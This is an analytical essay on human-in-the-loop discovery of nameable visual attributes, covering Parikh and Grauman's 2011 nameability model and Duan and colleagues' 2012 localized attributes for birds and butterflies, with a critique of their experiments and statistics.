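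Each group of two or more categories leads to one candidate, so with eight categories the system has at most 247 candidates for each kind of measurement. This leaves out many possible hyperplanes, including some that people could easily name. The system also picks each candidate for what it adds to the current vocabulary, without accounting for later choices, so it may miss a combination of attributes that would work better together.

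### Predicting whether a split has a name

The system now has a candidate that would help the classifier and must decide whether to show it to the person. Parikh and Grauman state the hypothesis behind this step on their poster: "There is structure in the visual properties people can name." They assume that the hyperplanes of nameable attributes occupy only part of the space of all hyperplanes, and that a program can learn the shape of that part from examples.

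To do this, the program treats every hyperplane as a point. In a seven-dimensional feature space, a hyperplane has seven weights and a constant, so each split is a point with eight coordinates:

$$t = (w_1, \ldots, w_7, b)$$

The splits that people have accepted form a cloud of such points, which Parikh and Grauman model with a mixture of probabilistic principal component analyzers. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the few directions in which a cloud varies most, but it does not measure how probable a new point is. Tipping and Bishop (1999), in *Mixtures of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysers*, turned it into a probability model and combined several of these models to approximate a curved cloud with flat pieces.

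Parikh and Grauman used five flat pieces, or components, with three dimensions each. A component treats each nameable split as the result of a random process:

$$t = L u + \mu + \varepsilon, \qquad u \sim N(0, I_3), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I_8)$$

The process starts at the component's center $\mu$ and moves a random amount $u$ along three directions, which are the columns of the matrix $L$. It then adds a little noise $\varepsilon$ in all eight dimensions. The points from component $i$ therefore follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $S_i = L_i L_i^\top + \sigma_i^2 I$. The whole model is a weighted sum of the five:

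$$p(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \pi_i \, N(t;\, \mu_i, S_i), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{5} \pi_i = 1$$

The system shows a candidate to the person if $p(t)$ is above a threshold and discards it otherwise. It chooses the threshold by cross-validation, trying different values on examples that it left out when fitting the model. $p(t)$ is a density that measures how closely the candidate resembles accepted splits, not the probability that a person will find a name for it.

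To fit the mixture, Tipping and Bishop use the expectation-maximization algorithm, which alternates between two steps. In the first, it calculates how much responsibility each component has for each accepted split $t_n$:

$$R_{ni} = \frac{\pi_i \, N(t_n;\, \mu_i, S_i)}{p(t_n)}$$

In the second step, it updates each component, weighting every split by this responsibility. The new $\pi_i$ is the average responsibility, and the new center is the weighted average of the splits. The three directions are those in which the weighted splits vary most, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the average variance in the remaining five. Each repetition makes the accepted splits at least as probable under the model as before. The algorithm eventually reaches a solution that small changes cannot improve, though a better one may exist.

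Within one component, the density depends on a squared distance with two parts:

$$E^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \frac{a_j^2}{k_j} + \frac{\|r\|^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $a_j$ is how far the candidate lies from the center along the component's $j$-th direction, $k_j$ is the variance in that direction, and $r$ is the part of the candidate's position that the three directions don't account for. The density is proportional to $e^{-E^2/2}$. Since $\sigma^2$ is normally smaller than the $k_j$, the density drops more sharply as a split moves out of the flat piece than as it moves away from the center within it.

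The example has two measurements, so a hyperplane has three coordinates, and the candidate is the point (−4, 8, 1). Suppose the system started with splits that people had named on other images, and that one component with a single direction describes them. Its center is (−1, 5, 0), its direction is (−2/3, 2/3, 1/3), and the variance is 9 in that direction and 0.5 in the others. The candidate differs from the center by (−3, 3, 1), which is almost entirely along the component's direction, and its $E^2$ is 2.5. A second split, $2x_1 + 6x_2 - 3 > 0$, is the same distance from the center, but mostly perpendicular to that direction, and its $E^2$ is 27.7. The density is about 0.012 at the candidate and 0.00000004 at the second split. With a threshold of 0.001, the system shows the candidate and discards the second split.

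### Is the assumption plausible?

Part of this assumption follows from geometry. Tilting a hyperplane slightly moves few images to the other side, so a split very close to a named one will usually deserve the same name. The mixture relies on a stronger assumption, because it also gives a high density to splits that lie between several named ones on the same flat piece, even if these have different names. A split halfway between "green" and "open" may be one that people call "rural", or it may mean nothing to them.

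Parikh and Grauman cite two precedents for this assumption. Researchers had used statistical regularities of natural images to help with tasks such as removing haze from photographs, and others had found that good predictors for several related tasks share a common structure. Neither precedent involves language. The second shows that useful classifiers can resemble one another, but the discarded candidates are useful classifiers too, so the assumption had to be tested on people's answers. In the 2011 experiments, the model predicted nameability better than chance.

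Multiplying all of a hyperplane's coordinates by −1 gives the same hyperplane with its sides exchanged, so "open" and "enclosed" could name the same split but lie at opposite points. Unless the program fixes which side counts as positive, accepting one does not make the other more probable. The margin on each side of an SVM's hyperplane is $1/\|w\|$, so the model could also learn from the length of the weight vector that people tend to name splits with wide margins, as well as learning which directions they name.

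A mixture of this size needs many examples. Each component's covariance has 22 free parameters, compared with 36 for an unrestricted covariance in eight dimensions. Including the centers and weights, the five components have 154 parameters in total. In the experiments, the system skipped the nameability test until the person had accepted three splits. Three points lie in a plane, so they cannot determine even one three-dimensional piece, let alone five. In the first rounds of testing, the model can do little more than favor splits close to the accepted ones.

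Parikh and Grauman also allow the system to start with nameable splits from another set of images, which would avoid this slow beginning. This requires the coordinates to mean the same thing in both sets, but the seven dimensions in their experiments depended on the categories used to compute them. A weight of 2 on the third dimension therefore had different meanings for scenes and animals. They left finding a universal space of nameable splits, based on standard measurements, to future work.

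The mixture describes only accepted splits, so a rejection can affect only the threshold. Duan, Parikh and colleagues later trained a classifier on both accepted and rejected candidates, in a system for parts of birds and butterflies (*Discovering Localized Attributes for Fine-grained Recognition*).

The model learns from the person's answers and also selects which splits the person sees, so it could end up proposing only variations on the first few attributes. Parikh and Grauman reply that the components cover the space between known examples as well as the examples themselves. They add that the system chooses candidates to resolve remaining confusions, which favors variety, and that lowering the threshold makes the model less selective.

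The point about confusions is convincing for near-copies of an existing attribute. Once "natural" is in the vocabulary, another split that puts forests and meadows on the same side cannot help separate them, so the system will not choose it for that purpose. But the reply does not cover a nameable split that lies far from all the accepted ones. The model gives such a split a low density, so the system discards it and the person never gets to correct the mistake. Interpolation doesn't help because the split is not between known examples. A lower threshold would help, but it would also let through more splits without names.

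The model can also adapt to one person's way of naming things. It uses only the fact that the person found a name, so one person can call a split "rural" and another can call it "green" without contradiction.

### Showing a hyperplane to a person

A person cannot look at a hyperplane in seven dimensions, so the system has to show it through photographs. It could simply put random images from the two sides next to each other, but these would differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the split. Parikh and Grauman instead arrange images by their signed distance from the hyperplane,

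$$d(x) = \frac{w^\top x + b}{\|w\|}$$

and try to keep everything else about them the same.

The program finds the range of distances from the hyperplane that contains 95% of the training images, which leaves out extreme cases. It divides this range into 15 bins of equal width. From each bin, it takes the three images closest to the median in all dimensions other than the one being shown. These 45 images form a collage three high and fifteen wide. Shaded borders indicate each image's distance from the hyperplane, and fading bars above and below the collage show where the images change from one side of the hyperplane to the other.

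In the example, suppose 95% of the images have distances between −0.2 and 1.0, so each bin is 0.08 wide. Typical meadows (−0.11) are in the second bin from the left and typical forests (0.11) in the fourth, and the hyperplane runs through the third. Streets (0.51) are in the ninth and tall buildings (0.80) in the thirteenth. From left to right, the person therefore sees meadows, forests, streets and tall buildings, although the program created the split only to separate forests from meadows.

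The remaining dimension in this example is the position along the dividing line, which is proportional to $2x_1 + x_2$. It is 1.5 for typical forests and meadows, 0.7 for streets and 0.9 for tall buildings, so the median over all the images is between these values. The program picks images near the median, which are forests and meadows with less green than usual and streets and buildings with more. This reduces the difference in color between the two ends of the collage and makes it easier to notice that the scenes become more upright from left to right.

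The method can only hold constant what the program measures. In the Gist experiments, the images in a collage could differ in anything that the seven numbers did not capture, and a person might name one of those differences instead. The measured features can also vary, because if a bin contains few images, the three closest to the median may still be far from it, and they can deviate in six of the seven dimensions.

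Parikh and Grauman acknowledge that the display loses information. The animal dataset had 200 training images in each of eight categories, so a collage showed fewer than 3% of them. They tried other ways of choosing the images, including searching for dense clusters in the remaining dimensions, and got similar collages. They also cite earlier experiments in which people reliably arranged pictures by properties such as openness and roughness. However, those people had chosen the properties themselves, and a property chosen by a program may be harder to recognize.

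### The answer and the next round

The person looks at the collage and either types a name or rejects the candidate. The name can be any words that suit the application. In the experiments, people also indicated whether the property increased or decreased from left to right, which identifies the side of the split the name belongs to.

If the person in the example types "tall", the program adds the hyperplane to the vocabulary as a second attribute and computes its value for all 400 training images. It then retrains the category classifier on both attributes and adds the point (−4, 8, 1) to the nameability model's training examples. A typical forest now has the values 1,1, a meadow has 1,0, and streets and tall buildings both have 0,1.

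With plausible numbers of exceptions, the classifier recognizes 86 forests, 90 meadows and 95 tall buildings, and its accuracy rises from 47.5% to about 68%. It still misclassifies 80 of the streets as tall buildings, because the two attributes do not distinguish streets from tall buildings. The weight between forest and meadow falls from 45 to 8.5, while the weight between street and tall building stays at 40, so the next round starts with streets and tall buildings.

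The word "tall" plays no part in these calculations and does not change the SVM's split. The program does not check whether the images on the positive side show tall things. It could therefore label a low stone wall with many vertical edges "tall". The name describes what one person saw in 45 pictures, so the system can make the same kind of mistake as the "wheel" classifier that had learned to detect "metallic". Farhadi and colleagues could measure that mistake because they had a human label for each image. In this system, a person provides only a word for the whole split.

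If the person rejects the candidate, or the model predicts that it has no name, the vocabulary does not change and the system moves on to the next group (streets and tall buildings in the example). After trying the groups from the first cut, it cuts the graph into more, smaller groups. It never generates the same candidate twice. If none of these groups produces a named attribute, it tries random sets of categories.

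The system can also use both Gist and color. It alternates between the two spaces, with a separate nameability model for each, until it finds a candidate that seems nameable. The vocabulary can therefore include both layout and color attributes, although each attribute uses only one kind of measurement.

The loop ends when the vocabulary is large enough or the person runs out of time. In the 2011 experiments, Parikh and Grauman collected people's answers first and then ran the system as if a person were giving them one by one. This was possible because there were few enough possible candidates to show people all of them beforehand, and the only part of an answer that affects later rounds is whether the person accepted the split.

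## What annotators could name in the 2011 experiments

Parikh and Grauman used photographs of eight kinds of outdoor scene (coast, forest, highway, inner city, mountain, open country, street and tall building) and eight animals (elephant, giant panda, giraffe, gorilla, leopard, lion, polar bear and sheep). They picked animals that share some properties but are still distinct, and tried no other selection. Each category had 200 images for training and 100 for testing. They measured both sets of images by layout (Gist) and by color, which gave four combinations with 247 possible splits each, or 988 in total. Twenty Mechanical Turk workers judged each split, giving 19,760 answers. A smaller experiment with faces brought the total to about 25,000.

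A live user would see only the splits that the system proposes in one session, at most 25 in these experiments. Because only the verdict affects later rounds, a simulation that looks up stored verdicts runs the same way as a live session with a user who gives the same verdicts. The simulation also let Parikh and Grauman compare several versions of the system on the same answers.

The simulation used stored verdicts averaged over 20 people, which are steadier than one person's judgment. A single user might reject a split that most workers found obvious, or tire after several collages. The simulation therefore did not test whether the nameability model can adapt to one person's habits, although Parikh and Grauman list this adaptability as one of its advantages.

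### Obvious and subtle splits

Each worker saw the split as a collage of photographs, named the property that changes from left to right, and rated how obvious it was, from 1 ("very subtle") to 4 ("obvious"). The instructions allowed properties such as color, layout or general feel, but not the names of objects, scenes or animals. Parikh and Grauman counted a split as nameable if its average rating was above 3. In the supplement, where they mark example splits as named or unnamed, they also count an average of exactly 3 as named.

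The nameable splits in the paper include "congested" for scene layout, "green" for scene color and "spotted" for animal layout. One unnameable split has elephants, lions, polar bears and sheep on one side and gorillas, giraffes and giant pandas on the other. The program can separate the two groups, but it is hard to think of a word for the difference, even with a list of the animals.

Of all the ratings, 4% were "very subtle", 19% "somewhat subtle", 44% "somewhat obvious" and 32% "obvious", so about three quarters of the answers rated the difference as at least somewhat obvious. Workers who saw no difference had no way to report that. Parikh and Grauman avoided the word "unnameable" because they wanted workers to look for a pattern in every collage instead of quickly dismissing the difficult ones. Even "very subtle" implied that there was a difference, so the 4% is not an estimate of how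 many splits have no name.

A slightly different cutoff could considerably change the share of splits that count as nameable, because the average of all the ratings is about 3.05, almost exactly at the cutoff. If the averages for individual splits lie evenly on both sides of it, roughly half of the splits count as nameable.

It is also unclear how well the workers agreed. Parikh and Grauman report that the standard deviation of the ratings exceeded 0.25 for only 3% of the collages, and they say on the poster that subjects were similarly confident 97% of the time. With 20 whole-number ratings, a standard deviation below 0.25 would require at least 19 workers to give the same rating, which is hard to believe for a judgment like this. The 0.25 threshold may refer to ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, which would make it 0.75 points on the original scale. The standard deviation of all the ratings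 pooled is only about 0.8 points, so in that case the workers may have agreed only loosely.

### Does an obvious split have a name?

Parikh and Grauman's evidence that obvious differences are easier to name is that workers agreed more often on a word for them. On average, about 12 of 20 workers gave the same word for the 50 most obvious splits, compared with about 6 of 20 for the 50 most subtle. Some subtle differences are still easy to name, such as a slight change from dull green to brighter green. A change in the mood of a scene may be plain to see but hard to put into words.

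Psychologists often use this kind of agreement to measure nameability directly. Zettersten and Lupyan (2020), in *Finding categories through words*, write that there is no single agreed way to measure it and describe two common ones. Modal agreement is the share of people who give the most frequent name, here 60% and 30%. Simpson's diversity index also takes the other answers into account:

$$D = \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

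where $N$ is the number of answers and $n_i$ is how many people gave the $i$-th name. It equals the chance that two randomly chosen people gave the same name. If 12 of 20 workers agree, $D$ is between 0.35 (the other eight all give different words) and 0.49 (the other eight agree on a second word). If only 6 agree, it is between 0.08 and 0.24. By this measure too, the obvious splits were easier to name, whatever the remaining answers were.

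For comparison, Lefebvre, Turcotte and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Influences on Name Agreement*, asked 211 French speakers to name photographs of 237 common objects. On average, about 84% gave the most frequent name. The obvious splits had less agreement than these objects, as one would expect, since it is easier to name an umbrella than to describe what changes across 45 photographs. Agreement on the subtle splits was close to that for the worst photographs in the set, which was 25% in Quebec and 33% in France.

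The 30% may even overstate how much people saw in the subtle splits. Words like "big" and "black" fit many pictures of animals, so several workers might give them for any collage. Parikh and Grauman describe no control with the photographs in random order, which would have shown how often workers agree when there is nothing to name. The two averages also cover only the ends of the scale. Many splits probably have ratings close to 3, the cutoff for counting as nameable, and the paper gives no word agreement for them.

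A split with low agreement may still be useful to the person who names it, since the system needs only a user who can find a name. Zettersten and Lupyan accept that people can have different but equally ready names for the same thing, such as "handbag" and "purse", but they point to research in which group agreement strongly predicts how easily individuals can name something. Agreement also matters more if a second person will use the name.

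People may also understand a difference that they cannot name. Melenhorst, Menendez Blanco and Larson make this objection to the 2011 experiments in *A Crowdsourcing Procedure for the Discovery of Non-Obvious Attributes of Social Image* (2014). They argue that someone who has never heard of minimalism can still rank pictures of living rooms from minimalist to homey. They also object that the workers saw the images without context and with instructions about what counted as a property. In their procedure, workers imagined they were choosing stock for a fashion shop, compared three photographs of clothes, and explained in a few sentences which were alike. This can bring out distinctions that a request for a property would miss, but the answers take much more work to evaluate because the researchers have to read them and sort them into themes by hand.

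### Words that did not fit the measurements

The answers included many words that describe nothing the program had measured. Parikh and Grauman print a random sample of them:

| Images and features | Some of the workers' words |
|---|---|
| Scenes, color | coastal, warmth, slope, snow, architecture, evergreen |
| Scenes, layout | rural, serene, paved, brown, educational establishments |
| Animals, color | dotted, long-neck, lonely, attacking, gloomy, orange |
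| Animals, layout | thick fur, short-neck, sad, endangered, white and black, unfriendly |

Gist measures edges, so a split in the Gist space cannot be based on "brown". A color histogram contains no positions or shapes, so it cannot measure the length of a neck. When workers gave such names, they were naming something that occurred together with the measured difference. For example, giraffes have long necks and a characteristic color. If a split by color puts them at one end of the collage, "long-neck" reasonably describes the photographs but is wrong about what the classifier detects.

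"Endangered" and "unfriendly" are not visible properties. The ban on animal names may have encouraged such answers, since a worker who noticed that one side had the pandas and gorillas could not say so and had to look for something else they have in common. The table contains a sample of the different answers, and any of these words may come from a single worker. In the supplement, Parikh and Grauman acknowledge some errors but find the answers strongly consistent, especially for the splits that count as named.

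At least one ill-fitting name appeared in the system's descriptions. The system describes a category by listing the names of attributes that are positive for more than 90% of its images. When Parikh and Grauman applied it to zebras, which it had not been trained on, it produced "black", "white" and "long-neck". They call the descriptions qualitatively meaningful, and the first two words are correct. But "long-neck" suggests that the split with that name responds to something else zebras share with giraffes, perhaps the legs or the patterned coat. As with the "wheel" classifier that detected "metallic", the error shows only when the system is applied to a new kind of object.

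Annotators can also use the same word to mean different things. Kovashka and Grauman (2015), in *Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd*, gave workers dictionary definitions of 12 words, such as "open" and "ornate", and asked whether each word applied to various pictures. The workers fell into groups that used the same word for different visual properties. An "open" shoe could be open at the toe, at the heel or at both. Twelve workers who all write "open" under a collage may therefore disagree about which new images belong on the open side.

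More than half of the nameable splits were positive for at least three of the eight categories. This supports calling them attributes, because a split that picks out only giraffes is close to being a giraffe detector. However, up to half of the nameable splits may have applied to only one or two categories.

### Predicting which splits people would name

Parikh and Grauman tested the nameability model on each combination with leave-one-out cross-validation. They removed one split at a time, fitted the model to the remaining nameable splits, and checked whether it predicted the workers' verdict on the missing one. The predictions were significantly better than chance in all four combinations. Proposals that passed the model were also more likely to be nameable than proposals made without it.

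The improvement was modest. The scale of the published accuracy chart ends at 60%, so the model was right at most about three times in five. If chance is 50%, the model beat it by no more than about ten percentage points. The chart of acceptance rates ends at 70%, so for at least three in ten of the proposals the model let through, annotators still had no name.

Parikh and Grauman do not discuss whether the candidate splits were different enough from one another for this test, and there is reason to doubt that they were. Most groups of categories have eight neighbors that differ by a single category. Suppose the system separates the giraffes and leopards from the lions and sheep, and people call the split "spotted". If polar bears join the group, they will probably fall on the side of the lions and sheep, and the new hyperplane may be almost the same as the old one. If one of these splits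 were left out, its near-copy would remain among the examples, so the model could do well by recognizing copies without having learned anything general about which splits have names. Near-copies would also make the results look more statistically certain than they are, since the 247 splits would not be 247 independent cases.

Nobody has shown that this explains the result. One could check this by removing all similar hyperplanes along with the one under test, or by leaving out every split that involves a particular animal. The second test would be stricter, because a useful model should also work for categories whose splits nobody has judged.

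*What is the Best Way for Extracting Meaningful Attributes from Pictures?* (2016) nevertheless uses the idea of a shared structure to compare methods of attribute discovery, scoring each by how close its attributes lie to a subspace of meaningful ones. This avoids asking people about every new attribute, but the scores mean little if the subspace reflects the categories in one dataset more than how people name things.

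### More names for the same effort

Parikh and Grauman first tested how the system chooses splits, without regard to names. The system was more accurate when it focused on the categories it was currently confusing than when it always used all eight categories or picked two or four at random. They averaged the results over the four combinations, with ten trials each.

They then compared the full system with a version that had no nameability model and always proposed the split that would help the classifier most. Both versions could add a split to the vocabulary only if the workers found it nameable. With the same number of questions, the full system collected more named attributes and recognized new images more accurately. This also held when the full system could alternate between layout and color, and in a smaller test with the faces of six male celebrities.

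The higher accuracy is the more surprising part of this result, because a filter for nameability is bound to discard some splits that would help the classifier. Without the filter, however, many of the questions were about splits that the workers could not name, and those questions did not help the classifier.

The comparison counts questions, which is appropriate when a person's time is the main constraint. It does not show whether the full system's attributes were better on average than the other version's or only more numerous.

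### Hand-made lists

A second comparison gave both methods the same number of named attributes. For the animals, Parikh and Grauman took the 54 attributes from Animals with Attributes that vary among the eight species and added them to the vocabulary in random order. For the scenes, they used six properties from the research behind Gist: natural, open, perspective, size, diagonal plane and depth. A computer vision expert who was not an author decided which scenes had each property.

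The system's attributes led to higher accuracy than the hand-made list for animals, using either kind of feature, and for scenes using color features. The hand-made list did better for scenes using Gist features. Parikh and Grauman consider this unsurprising because Oliva and Torralba had designed Gist to capture exactly the properties on that list.

The animal comparison put the hand-made list at a disadvantage. The system chose each of its own attributes to resolve a current confusion, while attributes from the list were drawn at random, up to about 20 of the 54. Some of the listed attributes, such as "longneck", are also hard to detect from a color histogram. If the system had picked the most useful attributes from the list, the difference might have been smaller. Order matters less in the scene comparison, which ran until all six properties were in use.

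The scene result also shows how much the findings depend on the features used. The same six words did better than the discovered attributes with Gist features and worse with color features. Kovashka and Grauman later wrote that discovery methods are inherently biased by the features they use, since a space of color histograms has different salient splits from a space of local patterns. A property that the features don't capture can't appear as a clean split, even if its name is familiar.

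### What names cost in accuracy

Parikh and Grauman also plotted the accuracy of a classifier that used every split the system had found, named or not, which they call the upper bound. The gap between it and the full system's curve is the accuracy the system loses by requiring names. They describe this loss as the compromise an attribute-based system makes in exchange for descriptive power.

The text doesn't give the size of the gap, but the scales of the charts give a rough idea of the accuracies. For animals by color, accuracy stayed between about 20% and 35% even with all the splits, so requiring names can hardly have lowered it by more than 15 points. For scenes by layout, the scale runs from 20% to 80%. Guessing among eight categories would give 12.5%. A system limited to color would thus have lost much more accuracy from its choice of features than from requiring names.

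The upper bound uses more splits than the named vocabulary, so the gap is not evidence that the best splits were the ones without names. If the system makes 25 proposals and people name 12 of them, for example, the upper bound uses all 25 splits and the named vocabulary uses only 12. More splits usually give the classifier more information, so the larger set would probably do better even if the splits that got names had been chosen at random.

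A fair test would compare 12 splits that have names with 12 that don't, or check whether the accuracy a split adds tends to fall as its obviousness rises. Parikh and Grauman could have done either, since they had an average rating and a trained classifier for each of 988 splits, but they report neither. Their results show that some useful splits had no name, but not that more useful splits were harder to name.

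The reported results give little sign of a strong conflict between usefulness and nameability. Accuracy rose with a larger vocabulary. If the useful splits had been much harder to name than the rest, the nameability filter would have let through mostly useless ones, and accuracy would not have risen. The filter was only slightly better than chance, though, so a weaker conflict could have gone unnoticed. It is also possible that useful splits are easier to name, since a wide margin between two groups of images in the measurements helps the classifier and may also make the difference easier for a person to see.

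The effect of dropping unnameable differences also depends on how much the nameable ones already cover. For *PACO* (2023), a dataset of the parts and attributes of common objects, annotators described how pairs of objects differed and noted that more than half of the differences in shape involved something they could not name. The researchers removed shape from the list of attributes and found that the remaining ones were still enough to tell the objects apart. Color alone distinguished at least 75% of the pairs, and adding attributes beyond 40 hardly increased the number of pairs that could be distinguished. People judged these differences, so the result does not show how much accuracy a classifier would have lost without shape.

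## Local attributes of birds and butterflies

The animals in the 2011 experiments, such as giraffes and pandas, differ in color and outline. Two species of warbler can have the same outline and almost the same colors, and differ only in a bar on the wing. A bar that covers 1% of the picture affects at most 1% of the pixels in a color histogram, while changing the background from sky to leaves can affect most of them. A split based on coarse measurements of the whole picture therefore tends to follow the background, the light or the bird's pose.

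In 2012, Duan and colleagues built a system that looks for attributes in one region of each image, such as "white belly" or "red stripes on wings". As in the 2011 system, the program proposes candidates and a person names or rejects them, but this one must also find the region's location and size. With 60 training images and 100 regions in each, there are $100^{60}$, or $10^{120}$, ways to pick one region per image.

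### Picking one region per image

The program starts with pictures that have a species label and a box around each animal. It divides every picture into regions of similar appearance at several scales, so a wing can be its own region and also part of a larger one. After it discards the background, most pictures have about 100 to 150 regions. It describes each region by its color, contours, size, outline and position.

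The program then takes two species, calls one positive and the other negative, and looks for regions that resemble one another in the positive images and differ from those in the negative images. It does this with a latent conditional random field, a model that scores a whole set of choices by how well each one fits individually and how well they fit in pairs. "Latent" means that the training data do not include the right choices. If $l_i$ is the region picked in image $i$, $f(l_i)$ its measurements and $y_i$ the label of the image (+1 or −1), the program looks for the regions with the lowest energy:

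$$E = -\sum_i y_i\, w^\top f(l_i) + \sum_{i,j} \psi(l_i, l_j)$$

The first sum favors regions that a linear SVM with weights $w$ can easily assign to the right species. The second compares the regions in pairs:

$$\psi(l_i, l_j) = \begin{cases} \alpha^{+} \cdot D(l_i, l_j) + \beta^{+} & \text{both images positive} \\ \beta^{0} & \text{both images negative} \\ \alpha^{-} \cdot D(l_i, l_j) + \beta^{-} & \text{one of each} \end{cases}$$

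Here $D$ lists the distances between two regions in color, contours, size, outline and position, the $\alpha$ are weights for these distances, and the $\beta$ are constants. The program learns the weights and constants, but Duan and colleagues fixed the signs of the weights. Any difference between two positive images raises the energy. A difference in appearance between a positive and a negative image lowers the energy, while a difference in position still raises it. The program therefore tends to compare a belly with another belly rather than with a tail. Two negative images may differ freely, since birds without a red head can have heads of any other color.

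Training the SVM requires a choice of regions, which itself depends on the SVM. The program therefore starts with random regions, trains the SVM and the pairwise weights on them, picks new regions with the lowest energy it can find, and repeats. This usually takes three to five rounds. In one example, the regions settled on a bird's red head after three.

The best candidate may mean nothing to people, so the program looks for five candidates at once. It penalizes different candidates in proportion to how much their regions overlap in the same image, because otherwise it might find the same red head five times.

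To check a new picture for an attribute, the program adds the picture to the model and leaves the regions in the training images fixed. It tries every region of the new picture with both labels and takes the combination with the lowest energy. If the label is +1, the picture has the attribute, and the program also reports where it is.

### Which species and which candidate come next

The system next works on the two species that are most alike in the attributes found so far. It ranks the five candidates for this pair by how much each improves a simple classifier on images kept out of training, and shows the person the best one. If the person cannot name it, the system shows the second best, and so on. If the person can name none of the five, the system moves on to the next most similar pair.

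A recommender can change this order to save the person time. Duan and colleagues assumed that people find a candidate meaningful if it falls on the same part of the animal in every picture. The recommender divides the animal into four quadrants, measures how much the region overlaps each one, and averages the results over the positive images. Together with the mean and standard deviation of the region's area, this gives six numbers per candidate. The recommender uses these numbers and the person's earlier answers to train a classifier.

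If the overlap is the share of the region in each quadrant, a red head that is nearly always at the upper right might average 0.05, 0.9, 0 and 0.05, while a region whose position varies across the body averages about 0.25 in each quadrant. A large region that always covers the whole bird also averages 0.25 in each, but its larger area distinguishes it. The averages are less reliable if some birds face left and others right, because their heads are then in different quadrants.

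None of the six numbers describes color or texture, so the recommender cannot learn that people name red more readily than a particular mixture of browns. But learning from six numbers takes fewer examples than fitting the 154 parameters of the 2011 nameability model, and the numbers mean the same thing for birds and butterflies.

### What workers saw and what they wrote

The experiments used 25 of the 200 species in CUB, the bird dataset, with 60 images of each, and all 832 images of ten kinds of butterfly in the Leeds Butterfly dataset. Ten of the bird species were chosen at random, ten were the hardest for a classifier using whole-image color and Gist, and five were warblers. Duan and colleagues left out the other species because using all 200 would have required about a million answers (19,900 pairs of species, five candidates per pair, and ten people per candidate).

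Workers on Mechanical Turk saw some of the positive images with a soft spotlight on the chosen region. The spotlight blurred the region's border, which depended on the segmentation program. For butterflies, the researchers added a red outline to improve the contrast. For each candidate, ten workers named the highlighted part ("belly") and gave a word to describe it ("white"). They also rated their confidence from 1 ("no idea") to 4 ("very confident"), and a candidate counted as meaningful if its average rating was above 3. Unlike the 2011 scale, this one let workers report that they saw nothing.

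The test was weaker in one respect, because these workers saw only positive images, while the workers in 2011 saw both sides of the split. A worker who wrote "white belly" could not know whether the other species also had one. The name describes what the highlighted regions have in common, and the method relies on this also being what separates the species.

Duan and colleagues could check some of the names against the attribute labels that CUB provides for each image. They used equal numbers of images with and without each attribute, so guessing would be right half the time. The detectors were right on 83.3% of images for "red eye", 75.7% for "red forehead", 72.5% for "yellow belly" and 71.2% for "blue wing", but only 61.7% for "white crown" and 60.3% for "orange leg". A low figure may mean that the name is wrong, that the detector is weak or that the labels contain errors. Workers also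 came up with names that were not in the experts' list, such as "sharp bill" and "long/thin leg", so there were no labels to check them against.

Duan and colleagues do not report what share of the candidates workers named. Their charts plot the number of attributes collected against the number of questions asked. The attribute axis runs to about 50, and the question axis runs to about 80 for the warblers, 100 for the random species and the butterflies, and 140 for the hardest species. If the slower runs ended near the top of both axes, workers named between about 35% and 60% of the candidates. This is a guess from the scales, and the real shares may lie outside this range.

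### Accuracy with all attributes and with the named ones

Duan and colleagues compared four vocabularies, using both a linear SVM and a nearest-neighbor classifier:

- the named attributes from their system, without the recommender
- the experts' attributes that come with CUB (the butterfly dataset has none)
- the most discriminative candidate at each step, with unnamed ones removed at the end
- the most discriminative candidate at each step, named or not, which they call the upper bound

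The system's named attributes did significantly better than the experts' list and the vocabulary filtered at the end, on every dataset where the comparison was possible and with both classifiers. The paper gives the accuracies only as curves. The approximate range of each chart, which covers all the vocabularies, is in the last column:

| Dataset | Categories | Guessing | Range of the accuracy chart |
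|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest birds | 10 | 10% | 12–22% |
| Random birds | 10 | 10% | 15–35% |
| Warblers | 5 | 20% | 20–55% |
| Butterflies | 10 | 10% | 10–60% |

These accuracies are low by later standards, such as the 60.3% that Yan and colleagues reached on all 200 bird species.

As in 2011, the comparison may have put the experts' list at a disadvantage. Duan and colleagues do not say how they picked attributes from it, and many attributes that help distinguish 200 species will not vary among five warblers.

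Asking people to name attributes during the search helps because the system can try the next candidate when the best one for a pair of species has no name. Filtering the vocabulary at the end removes the unnamed candidate and may leave no attribute that separates the two species.

On their poster, Duan, Parikh and colleagues (2012) say the upper bound shows the "price paid for semantics", meaning the accuracy lost by using only named attributes. Judging by the chart's scale, this loss is at most about ten points for the hardest birds. The charts plot accuracy against the number of attributes, so the comparison avoids the 2011 problem of comparing vocabularies of different sizes.

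Even so, a gap would not mean that the unnamed attributes were more useful. Suppose each of the five candidates has a 50% chance of getting a name, regardless of how useful it is. The system then keeps the best candidate half the time, the second best a quarter of the time, and a worse one or none otherwise. The upper bound always uses the best, so the named vocabulary would be less accurate. Like the 2011 paper, this one does not directly compare the usefulness of named and unnamed candidates.

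With the recommender, the system collected more named attributes and reached higher accuracy with the same number of questions. The system also used the named attributes to label parts of birds in new pictures, including pictures of species it had not trained on, but Duan and colleagues give only examples of these labels.

Local attributes are not always better than measurements of the whole picture. Duan, Marchesotti and Crandall applied a related method to 14 car models in *Attribute-based Vehicle Recognition using Viewpoint-aware Multiple Instance SVMs*. Detailed measurements of the whole picture identified 88.2% of the test images, and adding 50 local attributes raised this to 89.57%. The chart for the attributes alone ends at 25%. Cars are rigid and people photograph them from a few standard angles, so whole pictures of cars are easier to compare than whole pictures of birds. The attributes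 also reduced each region to a single bit.

### Does a spotlight make naming easier?

In the 2011 collages, workers had to find what changed across 45 photographs for themselves, and answers such as "lonely" suggest that some of them did not. A spotlight shows workers where to look. If people can name a candidate only with the spotlight, the problem was the display, not the dimension. People might have been able to name some of the splits that went unnamed in 2011 if they had seen a spotlight, although a split that depends on edges all over the picture has no single region to highlight.

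The 2012 data cannot settle this, because every candidate had a spotlight. Comparing them with the 2011 results does not help either, because the pictures, measurements, questions and rating scale all differed. A proper test would show the same candidates to two groups of workers, one with the spotlight and one without. A third group could see the spotlight on an arbitrary body part, since people might well write "white belly" with confidence whenever someone points at a white belly, whether or not it separates the species.

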